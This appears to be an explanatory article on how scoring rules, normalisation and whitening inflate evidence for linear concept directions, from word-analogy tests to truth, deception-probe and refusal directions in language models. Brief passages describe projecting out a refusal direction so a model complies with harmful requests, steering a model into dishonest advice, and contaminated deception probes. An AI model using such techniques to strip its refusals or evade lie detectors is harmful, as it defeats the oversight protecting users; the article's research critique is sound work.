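# How evaluation choices inflate evidence for linear safety concepts in language models

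## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks and what these numbers encode. One popular answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as "this statement is true" or "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025.

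Concept directions matter for safety because they could be used to monitor and control a model. If deception had its own direction, a developer could monitor it while the model runs and raise an alarm. If refusing harmful requests had one, a developer could strengthen it, and an attacker could remove it. The evidence for such directions consists mostly of scores, which depend on how the researcher set up the evaluation as well as on the model. It is still unclear how much each contributes, a problem researchers faced earlier with word vectors.

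### Activations, projections and angles

At each layer and token, a language model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In the models researchers usually study, this vector has several thousand entries, so each activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector of length 1 in that space.

The dot product of an activation h and a direction v multiplies their matching entries and adds the results: h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d. It measures how far h lies along v. In the plainest sense, a concept is linear if this number alone is enough to tell whether the concept is present. A linear probe is a classifier that uses this number, with v learned from labelled examples. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance,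 and one below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

Researchers compare the directions of two vectors using cosine similarity, cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2, which would be unremarkable in two dimensions, is far larger than expected for random directions. But real activations are concentrated in some parts of the space, which makes random directions an easy baseline to beat.

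Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most. It subtracts the average of the points and then picks the unit vector v for which the projections h · v of the points h have the largest variance. PCA doesn't use labels, so the direction it finds may be unrelated to the concept being studied. It also finds only an axis, because projections onto v and −v have the same variance.

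### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression fits a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b separates the labelled examples as well as possible. A third method uses contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under study. It computes the difference between the activations in each pair, then takes the first principal component of those differences.

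A toy example with two-entry activations shows how much these can differ. It uses four prompts, an honest and a dishonest statement, each in a long and a short version. Honesty moves the activation along the horizontal axis, by (1, 0) for honest statements and (−1, 0) for dishonest ones. Length moves it along a slant, by (1, 2) for long statements and (−1, −2) for short ones. The honest activations are then (2, 2) for the long version and (0, −2) for the short one, and the dishonest activations are (0, 2) and (−2, −2).

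| Method | Direction | Cosine with the honesty axis | AUROC on the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Logistic regression | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| First component, pairs of equal length | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| First component, pairs of unequal length | (0.53, 0.85) | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points exactly along the honesty direction. It doesn't classify every statement correctly, because the short honest statement and the long dishonest one both project to 0. Logistic regression separates the classes better by choosing a direction at right angles to the length direction, which cancels the effect of length and leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this behaviour as a weakness of logistic regression for finding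 how a model represents a concept, because the direction that classifies better differs from the feature's direction.

The direction PCA finds depends on how the researcher pairs the examples. If both members of each pair have the same length, every offset is (2, 0) and the first component is the honesty axis. If the researcher pairs long examples with short ones, the offsets are (4, 4) and (0, −4), most of their squared length is vertical, and PCA mainly picks up length. The first component then has a cosine of only 0.09 with the logistic regression direction, though a paper could label either one "honesty". *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) illustrates the general point with a case where every offset is the same vector. The mean of the offsets recovers that vector exactly, but PCA can't, because it finds directions of variance and identical offsets don't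 vary.

Subtracting every pair in the same order and then centring the offsets would delete a constant offset. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering models, avoids this in one version by measuring both members of a pair from their midpoint (the table follows that version). *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) instead flips the sign of every other offset. The method must also determine which end of the axis means "honest". *EasySteer* uses labels for this, reversing the vector if the positive examples project lower on average than the negative ones. A direction from an "unsupervised" method may therefore still depend on labels for its sign.

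### Decoding, geometry and use

Saying that a model represents a concept such as honesty as a direction can mean at least three things: a probe can decode the concept from the model's activations, examples of the concept share a consistent geometry, or the model uses the direction to produce its behaviour. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls these measurement, subspace and intervention, respectively.

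Decoding is the easiest to show. It requires a probe that scores well on examples it has not seen, including some where the concept is no longer correlated with features that usually accompany it, such as length or topic. The result always depends on the data and on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent on the same kind of activations. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name its model, layer, concept and dataset. Without those details, "some concepts are linear" is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a concept that fails the test is not one of the "some".

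A claim about geometry is stronger than a claim that a concept can be decoded. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded if there is one unit vector u such that every offset is a positive multiple of u. This means that changing only that concept moves the representation in the same direction, whatever else the text is about. Real offsets are never exactly parallel, so the evidence has to be that offsets of true pairs line up better than offsets of mismatched ones. Successful decoding is not enough. In the toy model with unequal-length pairs, logistic regression separates the classes perfectly even though the two offsets have a cosine of −0.71.

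The cosine of the angle between two directions depends partly on the choice of coordinates, not only on the model. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but tripling the horizontal scale changes their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Park and colleagues showed that one can stretch a model's final-layer activations like this, apply the inverse stretch to the vectors for the output words, and leave every predicted probability unchanged. Training therefore does not single out one correct set of angles.

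To test whether a model uses a direction, the researcher has to intervene. Steering means adding a vector to the activations during a run, or removing one, and recording how the output changes. Zou and colleagues describe several levels of evidence, in which a good probe score shows only correlation. Stimulating or suppressing the activity and comparing the result with a baseline tests for a causal effect. Removing the activity and checking whether performance drops tests whether it is necessary, and removing it and then restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

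Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, give a simple example of stimulation. They computed a dishonesty direction for each of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and added the one from layer 15 during generation. The model then gave dishonest advice on all 20 of their test questions. They also converted the vector directly into word probabilities to check whether it merely promoted dishonest-sounding words. The most likely word was "fake", at under 1 per cent, and most of the others looked arbitrary, so it remained unclear how the steering worked.

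A direction can classify statements accurately but have little effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and used the resulting directions to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means direction scored 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. A strong effect also does not show that a direction represents the intended concept. A direction learned from nonfactual text, by contrasting likely with unlikely final words, scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the statements they tested on.

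There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish reading from steering. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and an offset are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Changing coordinates by a matrix A turns an offset v into Av, but a probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. In the toy model, the probe (2, −1) reads honesty perfectly, but adding it to an activation changes honesty by 2.5 steps and also shortens the statement by half a step.

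The three claims may still have a deeper link. Park and colleagues proved that their three notions coincide under a suitable choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Jiang and colleagues proved in a simplified model that next-word prediction and gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together push concepts towards parallel offsets, which is a reason to expect some linear structure. But as Lee and colleagues note, both theories cover only the last layer. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, so a safety claim about a middle layer needs separate evidence.

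### The safety claims at stake

Researchers derive truth directions from a model's activations on simple factual statements, true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They claim that in large enough models, a flat boundary separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones across many topics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the truth direction as the line perpendicular to that boundary.

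Zou and colleagues computed an honesty direction by telling a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person and following each instruction with the same statement. The direction is the first principal component of the differences between the paired activations. A model is honest in this sense if it asserts what it internally represents as true, even if it is mistaken, whereas truthfulness means avoiding false statements.

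Deception probes are linear probes meant to flag a model's own lies or misleading replies, ideally while the model is running. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) compared eight truth, lie and deception probes and found that they differ mainly in their training data. Some are trained on instructed lies, some on role-play with a motive to deceive, and one on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that occur alongside a concept can contaminate a direction drawn from contrasting examples, so it is doubtful that such data isolate deception.

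The claim about the refusal direction is the boldest of the four because it concerns how the model uses the direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and projecting the vector out made it comply with harmful ones. Projecting out replaces each activation h with h − (h · u)u, where u is the vector scaled to length 1. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but note that adding depends on the vector's length and projecting out doesn't, so the two results are about different mathematical objects.

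### King minus man plus woman

The older claim is about word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it in text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that simple arithmetic on these vectors captured relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen".

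Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, write the general form as b + (a* − a) ≈ b*, where (a, a*) and (b, b*) are two pairs in the same relation. With France and Paris as the first pair and China as b, the sum should be near Beijing. The test counts an analogy as correct if b* has the highest cosine similarity to the sum, excluding the three input words. Researchers took success to mean that the offsets Paris − France and Beijing − China are parallel, so that one direction encodes "capital of". Jiang and colleagues later stated a geometric claim of the same form for language models.

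The evidence from analogy tests looked strong for a while. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, scored 75 per cent on analogy tests but below 30 per cent on a larger and more varied set. Other researchers examined the scoring and found that a correct answer did not require parallel offsets. But Fournier and colleagues point out that many of these critiques conflated the claim that the test was bad with the claim that the regularities were absent. They built better measures and found that the test was flawed, but that several popular embeddings still encoded some of the relations.

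The history of word vectors is useful for judging the newer claims because the tools are much the same (offsets, averages, cosines, a choice of what to leave out), and researchers have already corrected the measurement behind the striking early scores. But an analogy test uses only a fixed table of vectors, with no later computation that an intervention could disturb. The history is therefore much more relevant to decoding and geometry than to whether a model uses a direction.

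## How did barring the input words inflate word-analogy scores?

When the analogy test adds and subtracts the vectors of three input words, the result is usually closest to one of those three words. The test excludes them as answers, and much of the score depends on this rule, so a high score doesn't show that the arithmetic usually leads to the right fourth word.

### The scoring rule

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known test set, often called the Google set. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capital cities, currencies, plurals and superlatives. Each question gives a, a* and b (such as France, Paris and China) and hides b* (Beijing). The scoring method computes x = b + a* − a and ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with x. It then deletes a, a* and b from the ranking and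 accepts the top remaining word only if it is exactly b*.

A random guess from several hundred thousand words would almost never be right, so a score of 60 or 70 per cent looks like strong evidence of parallel offsets. Readers can easily overlook the deletion of the input words, which Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), states in its introduction that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris "than to any other word vector". It mentions only later, again in a parenthesis, that the search discards the input words. The rule then became part of the standard software. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found it in the original word2vec code and in gensim, a popular word-vector library. They suspected that many people in the field did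 not know about it.

### Scores with the inputs left in

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the test without barring the input words, using word2vec vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia. The word nearest to x was the input word b in 93 per cent of cases and the input word a* in another 5 per cent, so at most 2 per cent of answers were correct. With the input words barred, the same vectors scored about 60 per cent.

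Other researchers found smaller but still very large drops. In *The word analogy testing caveat*, Schluter (2018) tested GloVe vectors of several sizes on the Google set and on the MSR set, which has 8,000 questions about grammatical forms. Nissim and colleagues used the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news text, and Fournier and colleagues tested the same vectors on BATS, a harder benchmark with 40 relations.

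| Vectors and test | Inputs barred (%) | Inputs allowed (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 50 dimensions, Google set | 46.24 | 30.43 | Schluter |
| GloVe, 100 dimensions, Google set | 63.19 | 33.47 | Schluter |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions, Google set | 71.85 | 19.42 | Schluter |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions, MSR set | 61.64 | 11.85 | Schluter |
| word2vec news vectors, Google set | 74 | 21 | Nissim and colleagues |
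| The same, multiplicative rule | 75 | 47 | Nissim and colleagues |
| word2vec news vectors, BATS inflections | 68.6 | 9.9 | Fournier and colleagues |
| word2vec news vectors, BATS world knowledge | 19.8 | 20.3 | Fournier and colleagues |

Barring the input words changes how models rank as well as how high they score. On the Google set, the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors score highest of the three sizes when the input words are barred, but lowest when they are allowed as answers. A researcher choosing a size by the standard score would have picked the one whose vector sums are most often closest to an input word.

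The amount of inflation also depends on the formula. The multiplicative formula multiplies a candidate's cosines with a* and b and divides by its cosine with a. When the input words are barred, as is standard, it scores only one point higher than addition, but its score falls far less when they are allowed.

In the last row of the table, barring the inputs lowers the score, probably because some BATS questions have an input as their correct answer. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) gives the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" The answer is "white", which the standard rule forbids. In most categories, though, barring the inputs raises the score a great deal.

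### Why the sum stays closest to an input

A short derivation, based on a decomposition by Fournier and colleagues, explains these results. Write o_a = a* − a for the offset taken from the first pair and o_b = b* − b for the one the second pair needs, so that x = b + o_a. Suppose all word vectors have length 1. Ranking words by cosine with x is then the same as ranking them by dot product with x, and b* beats b only if the following difference is positive:

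x · b* − x · b = (b · b* − 1) + o_a · o_b

The first term is a penalty for the distance between b and b*. The second is a reward for agreement between the two offsets. If ℓ is the length of o_b, then ℓ² = 2 − 2(b · b*), so the penalty equals −ℓ²/2. If o_a has the same length, the reward is ℓ² cos θ, where θ is the angle between the offsets. The sum is positive only if

cos θ > 0.5

which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In geometric terms, the boundary between "nearer to b" and "nearer to b*" lies halfway between the two words. The borrowed offset has to carry x past that halfway point, and it can't if most of its length points elsewhere.

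If the within-pair similarity (the cosine between b and b*) is 0.7, the penalty is −0.3 and the squared offset length is 0.6. Offsets with a cosine of 0.3 then give a reward of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so b* scores 0.12 below b. The reward cancels the penalty only when the cosine between the offsets reaches 0.5. A different within-pair similarity would change the size of the gap but not this threshold.

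Measured offsets fall well short of this threshold on average. For the word2vec news vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the mean cosine between offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflections (such as plurals and past tenses), 0.198 for world knowledge (such as capitals), 0.156 for words derived from other words (such as "baker" from "bake") and 0.031 for dictionary relations (such as synonyms and opposites). Some individual questions pass the threshold, but even the highest of these means corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the offsets as closer to orthogonal than to parallel.

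Schluter, as well as Rogers and colleagues, had offered a simpler explanation, that a* and a are so similar that their difference is almost zero and adding it barely moves b. Fournier and colleagues reject this because, if the offsets in a relation have similar lengths, a short offset also has only a short distance to cover from b to b*, which is why ℓ cancels out in the derivation. If the lengths differ, the threshold becomes the length of o_b divided by twice the length of o_a, so an unusually short borrowed offset does make the task harder. But Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are typically about as long as the word vectors themselves, so adding one moves b a long way, though mostly towards regions that contain no words.

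The same algebra shows which input wins. For unit vectors, the score of a* minus the score of b is a · b − a · a*. So b wins when a is more similar to a* than to b, and otherwise a* wins. Nissim and colleagues give the examples "short is to shorter as new is to new", where b wins, and "man is to king as woman is to king", where a* wins. They report that a* was the more common wrong answer, whereas Linzen found b almost every time. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different vectors and because swapping a* and b doesn't change x. If the question were "man is to woman as king is to what?", "king" would be b instead of a*.

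### What the deletion leaves to be tested

Once b is barred, b* only has to outscore the other words near b. Suppose again that the within-pair similarity is 0.7 and the offsets have equal length. Let the strongest rival be a word w whose cosine with b is 0.6, with the direction from b to w at right angles to the borrowed offset. Then w scores 0.40 below b, whatever the angle between the two pairs' offsets. The table assumes that a* does not have the top score.

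| Cosine between the offsets | Score of b* minus score of b | Answer, inputs allowed | Answer, inputs barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.06 | b* | b* |
| 0.3 | −0.12 | b | b* |
| 0 | −0.30 | b | b* |
| −0.1 | −0.36 | b | b* |
| −0.3 | −0.48 | b | w |

With the input words barred, the test gives the right answer even when the offsets are unrelated or point in slightly opposing directions, as long as b* is b's nearest neighbour by a reasonable margin.

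Linzen's baselines measure how often this happens with real vectors. The simplest ignores the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It was right on 70 per cent of plurals, because the nearest word to "banana" tends to be "bananas". Rogers and colleagues note that the full method did only about ten percentage points better on plurals. Another baseline reverses the offset, computing b − (a* − a), and still got 45 per cent of plurals right. A third drops a and returns the word closest to a* + b. It did better than the nearest-neighbour baseline in ten of the 14 categories.

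Plurals are an extreme case. Across all categories, the full method beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 36 points on the vectors that scored 60 per cent, so the offset clearly contributed. Linzen also compared vectors trained with different context windows, the number of surrounding words used in training. The narrowest window, two words on each side, scored lowest overall, at 53 per cent, but had the largest lead over the baseline, at 42 points. The widest, ten words on each side, scored 58 per cent but led by only 33 points. Subtracting the baseline only roughly measures the offset's contribution, because a question that proximity can solve may also have parallel offsets, but it reverses the ranking of these two sets of vectors.

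Linzen's second check was to reverse the questions, for example by going from Illinois to Chicago instead of from Chicago to Illinois. Reversal flips the sign of both offsets, so the cosine between them stays the same, and a pure test of parallel offsets should give the same result in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For US cities it fell from 69 to 17 per cent, plausibly because many cities share one state and a state's vector can't point to all of them. But it also fell from 90 to 53 per cent for common capitals, where countries and capitals match one to one. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline. The two directions differ mainly in how crowded the space around the target is, and this affects the analogy score.

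Rogers and colleagues approached the same question by sorting the BATS questions by the similarity of their words. Accuracy rose as b and b* got closer together, in GloVe as well as word2vec. Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, expressed the two contributions in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits. On the Google set, knowing that the answer lies near b supplied 15.3 of them on average, and the offset added 1.8. For plurals the offset added only 0.5 bits, but for superlatives it added 5.1 and raised accuracy from 1.3 to 46.6 per cent. (Montalvão's accuracy is a smoothed estimate that uses the rank of the correct word, so it doesn't match the ordinary score exactly.)

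The bit count makes the offset look weaker than accuracy does. It credits proximity with ruling out hundreds of thousands of words that no sensible method would consider, and credits the offset only with choosing among the few that remain. Montalvão argues instead that accuracy exaggerates the offset, since 1.2 bits were enough to raise accuracy on nationality questions from 29.5 to 68.8 per cent. By both measures, the offset matters much more in some categories than in others, which a single average score hides.

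If "capital of" is the main difference between France and Paris, the two vectors should otherwise be similar, as Fournier and colleagues acknowledge. But words can be close for many reasons, and the test gives the same credit for all of them.

### Why the answer could not be "doctor"

The deletion also had consequences outside the benchmark. Researchers and journalists used analogies, often "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", to show that word vectors reflect social prejudice. Nissim and colleagues point out that "doctor" is one of the three inputs. The code removes the inputs before choosing an answer, so it could never return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors were, even though that is arguably the answer unbiased vectors should give.

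A rerun of well-known examples applied the standard additive rule to the news vectors. With the input words barred, "man is to doctor as woman is to" returned "gynecologist", "he is to doctor as she is to" returned "nurse", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" returned "homemaker". With the input words allowed, the first two returned "doctor" and the third returned "computer programmer".

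The second set of answers doesn't show that the vectors are free of gender bias. This arithmetic returns an input word by default, so the answer would be "doctor" unless the step from "doctor" to "nurse" were strongly aligned with the step from "man" to "woman". The vectors could encode a considerable gender stereotype without meeting that condition. Both versions of the test are poor at detecting bias, because one can never return "doctor" and the other returns it almost automatically. Nissim and colleagues cite other evidence that the bias exists and conclude that analogies are probably the wrong tool for detecting it.

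Barring the input words is legitimate when the expected answer differs from them, as "actress" does in "he is to actor as she is to actress". But nobody has specified a correct answer for "man is to doctor as woman is to", and the rule always forces a word other than "doctor".

### The comparison with a human solver

The best defence of barring the input words is that people rule them out too. Someone who is asked "France is to Paris as China is to what?" won't answer "China", and the questions in the Google set nearly always call for a fourth word that differs from the other three. If the aim is to build a program that solves analogies, there is no reason to leave this rule out.

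Linzen grants that a person who understood the task would probably exclude the input words too. But the exclusion rule is part of the solver, and the researchers' conclusion was about the vectors. If a useful heuristic improves the solver, its success is weaker evidence about how the space is organised. For plurals, excluding the input words and picking the nearest neighbour reaches 70 per cent accuracy without using any offset.

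This reply seems right, and recent work on human analogies strengthens it. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared how people and six language models completed 846 word analogies. They used GloVe vectors to rank about 2.2 million candidate words in two ways, by closeness to b + a* − a and by closeness to b alone. The top 0.1 per cent of the first ranking contained 78 per cent of the human answers and 86 per cent of the models' answers. The top 0.1 per cent of the second contained 84 and 89 per cent. Similarity to b alone therefore predicts a good deal of what human solvers say too, so resembling a human solver is weak evidence of parallel offsets.

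Liu and colleagues also found some support for the offset idea. People gave higher ratings to completions whose offsets were better aligned in GloVe, and closeness to b did not explain their preferences. But alignment inside four of the language models predicted the ratings much less well than alignment in GloVe did. A system can produce answers that fit the parallelogram without storing the relation as an offset.

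### The same arithmetic on language-model activations

A linear probe doesn't search a vocabulary, so barring the input words can't inflate its AUROC. The problem can return when researchers do word arithmetic on activations. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried this with Llama-2-7b, an open language model, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They gave the model each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the activation at the word's last token. They then checked, for example, whether Beijing was the nearest neighbour of Athens − Greece + China. Accuracy was 47 per cent with raw activations and 80 per cent after they transformed the activations with the weights of 80 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy word meanings.

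Feucht and colleagues report that on tasks with low accuracy, such as forming present participles, the wrong answer was often one of the words in the sum. So the input words were still candidates, and a correct answer had to score higher than they did. By the derivation above, this requires offsets with a cosine above about 0.5, so a score of 80 per cent is much stronger evidence of parallel offsets here than on the standard word-vector test.

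But the search covered only the words in the task, such as a list of cities and countries, and not the model's whole vocabulary. The original currency task has just 30 countries. A short list raises the score expected from guessing, which Feucht and colleagues plot alongside their results. It also removes any outside word that might have been closer to the sum than Beijing. Feucht and colleagues did not bar the input words, but they restricted the candidates in a different way, so their scores are not directly comparable with the word-vector scores in either column of the first table.

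## When does normalising or whitening create the geometry it seems to reveal?

Most analogy programs rescale every word vector to length 1 before doing arithmetic. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Researchers use both steps to remove differences they consider unimportant. But claims about geometry concern lengths and angles, so either step can produce the pattern a researcher then reports.

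### Length normalisation in the analogy test

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the analogy rule amounts to a weighted sum of three word similarities. When the vectors have length 1, the rule picks the word w that maximises cos(w, b) + cos(w, a*) − cos(w, a). Without normalisation, each term is multiplied by the length of its input vector, so an input word whose vector is twice as long counts twice as much.

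Schluter ran the test both ways on GloVe vectors. All scores are percentages.

| Vectors and test | Inputs barred, normalised | Inputs barred, raw | Inputs allowed, normalised | Inputs allowed, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dimensions, Google set | 46.24 | 20.58 | 30.43 | 17.96 |
| 100 dimensions, Google set | 63.19 | 49.92 | 33.47 | 34.44 |
| 300 dimensions, Google set | 71.85 | 65.32 | 19.42 | 25.94 |
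| 50 dimensions, MSR set | 35.56 | 10.01 | 20.36 | 6.90 |
| 100 dimensions, MSR set | 55.09 | 35.58 | 24.87 | 18.06 |
| 300 dimensions, MSR set | 61.64 | 51.58 | 11.85 | 12.84 |

Schluter concluded that much of the success in analogy testing came from normalising the vectors onto a sphere. The results for 50-dimensional vectors fit this conclusion, since these vectors lose more than half their Google analogy score without normalisation. The 300-dimensional vectors fit it poorly because they lose only 6.5 points out of 72, and they score higher without normalisation when the input words are allowed as answers.

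Schluter also noted that the average vector has a length between 4 and 5, far from 1. That can't matter by itself, because dividing every vector by 5 leaves all the cosines unchanged, so only differences in length between vectors matter. Relative to the average length, these differences are slightly larger at 300 dimensions (a standard deviation of 24 per cent) than at 50 (19 per cent), although normalisation has a much bigger effect at 50.

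Unequal vector lengths may explain part of the reversal at 300 dimensions. The threshold of 0.5 for the cosine between the two offsets assumes that all vectors have the same length. If b is one standard deviation shorter than average and the words of the first pair are one standard deviation longer, the threshold drops to about 0.30. If b is longer and the words of the first pair are shorter by the same amounts, it rises to 0.82. Since most offsets have cosines below 0.5, questions with the lower threshold should gain more than questions with the higher threshold lose. But the same reasoning predicts a gain at 50 dimensions, where the score fell from 30 to 18.

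The table shows that the score depends on a choice the researcher makes, but not that the raw vectors are correct. A vector's length might carry meaning, or it might reflect something incidental, such as word frequency, and Schluter's comparison can't distinguish between the two.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whitening replaces each vector x in a set with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is the set's average and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. This shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little.

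Whitening can make two vectors orthogonal whatever they represent. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Without centring, their mean squared projection is 0.9 along the direction of (3, 1) and 0.1 at right angles to it. Whitening divides the projections onto these two directions by √0.9 and √0.1, which turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

The case for whitening in language models comes from the last layer, where each token y gets a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Here λ is the model's final activation and γ(y) is the token's output vector. These probabilities don't determine a unique set of angles between vectors, so Park and colleagues proposed in 2023 to choose the angles with a "causal inner product". Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject,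 are at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the output vectors. Orthogonality between such concepts guided the choice of coordinates, so finding it afterwards is only partly a discovery.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to hierarchies. They give a concept such as "animal" a vector that has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of 0 with every other word. Pushing the model towards animal words should not change the relative odds of mammal and bird words. They derive from this that the animal vector is at right angles to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. They also predict that the values of a natural category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

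The test used Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional vectors. The categories were 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to 0, as predicted. Centring the output vectors without whitening them moved the cosines away from 0, so the right angles depend on the whitening.

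Park and colleagues also added the plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. At the last layer, the change in log-odds equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, for any input text. The intervention therefore measures the same geometry again rather than providing a separate causal test.

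### The same picture from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots looked much like those for animals, as did a plot of words for joy and sadness, two emotions they had expected to point in opposite directions. The plots for animal categories also looked the same after they replaced the model's output vectors with random ones.

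The simplices were almost certain to appear, because any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle and any four that aren't in one plane form a tetrahedron. A random extra point is also very unlikely to fall inside the shape. In 2,048 dimensions, this would become likely only if the number of categories were about 300 digits long. Kiho Park, the original paper's first author, replied that the theory makes a stronger prediction, that the words of each category gather at the corners, though Park added that in practice they are slightly dispersed around them.

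### Why whitening produces right angles

The simplest case is a vocabulary with no more vectors than dimensions. Golechha and colleagues sketch a proof for it, and a cleaner version is short. Let the columns of a matrix X be k linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, with k ≤ d. The singular value decomposition factors X into U D Vᵀ. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles, D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and V is a k × k orthogonal matrix. Without centring, the matrix that whitening has to turn into the identity is

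S = XXᵀ/k = U D² Uᵀ/k

Within the space that the vectors span, its inverse square root is √k U D⁻¹ Uᵀ. Multiplying X by this gives

Y = √k U D⁻¹ Uᵀ U D Vᵀ = √k U Vᵀ, and therefore YᵀY = k I

The entries of YᵀY are the dot products between the whitened vectors, and the dot product of any two different vectors is 0. The original dot products were V D² Vᵀ, but whitening cancels D. If the researcher also subtracts the average first, as Park and colleagues do, every pair has a cosine of −1/(k − 1), so the points form a regular simplex, again whatever they represent.

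Made-up hierarchies now satisfy the theorem too. Golechha and colleagues take six tokens, a to f, and call the first three "bleggs". Token a is a special type of blegg called a "lant". Suppose the whitened tokens are orthogonal with length 1 and each category's vector is the average of its members. Then blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3, so

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0

Golechha and colleagues use sums, for which this product is −2, but averages fit the original definition. The result holds whenever the token vectors are orthogonal and equally long and the child category's words are a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix to the published paper and attribute it to set inclusion.

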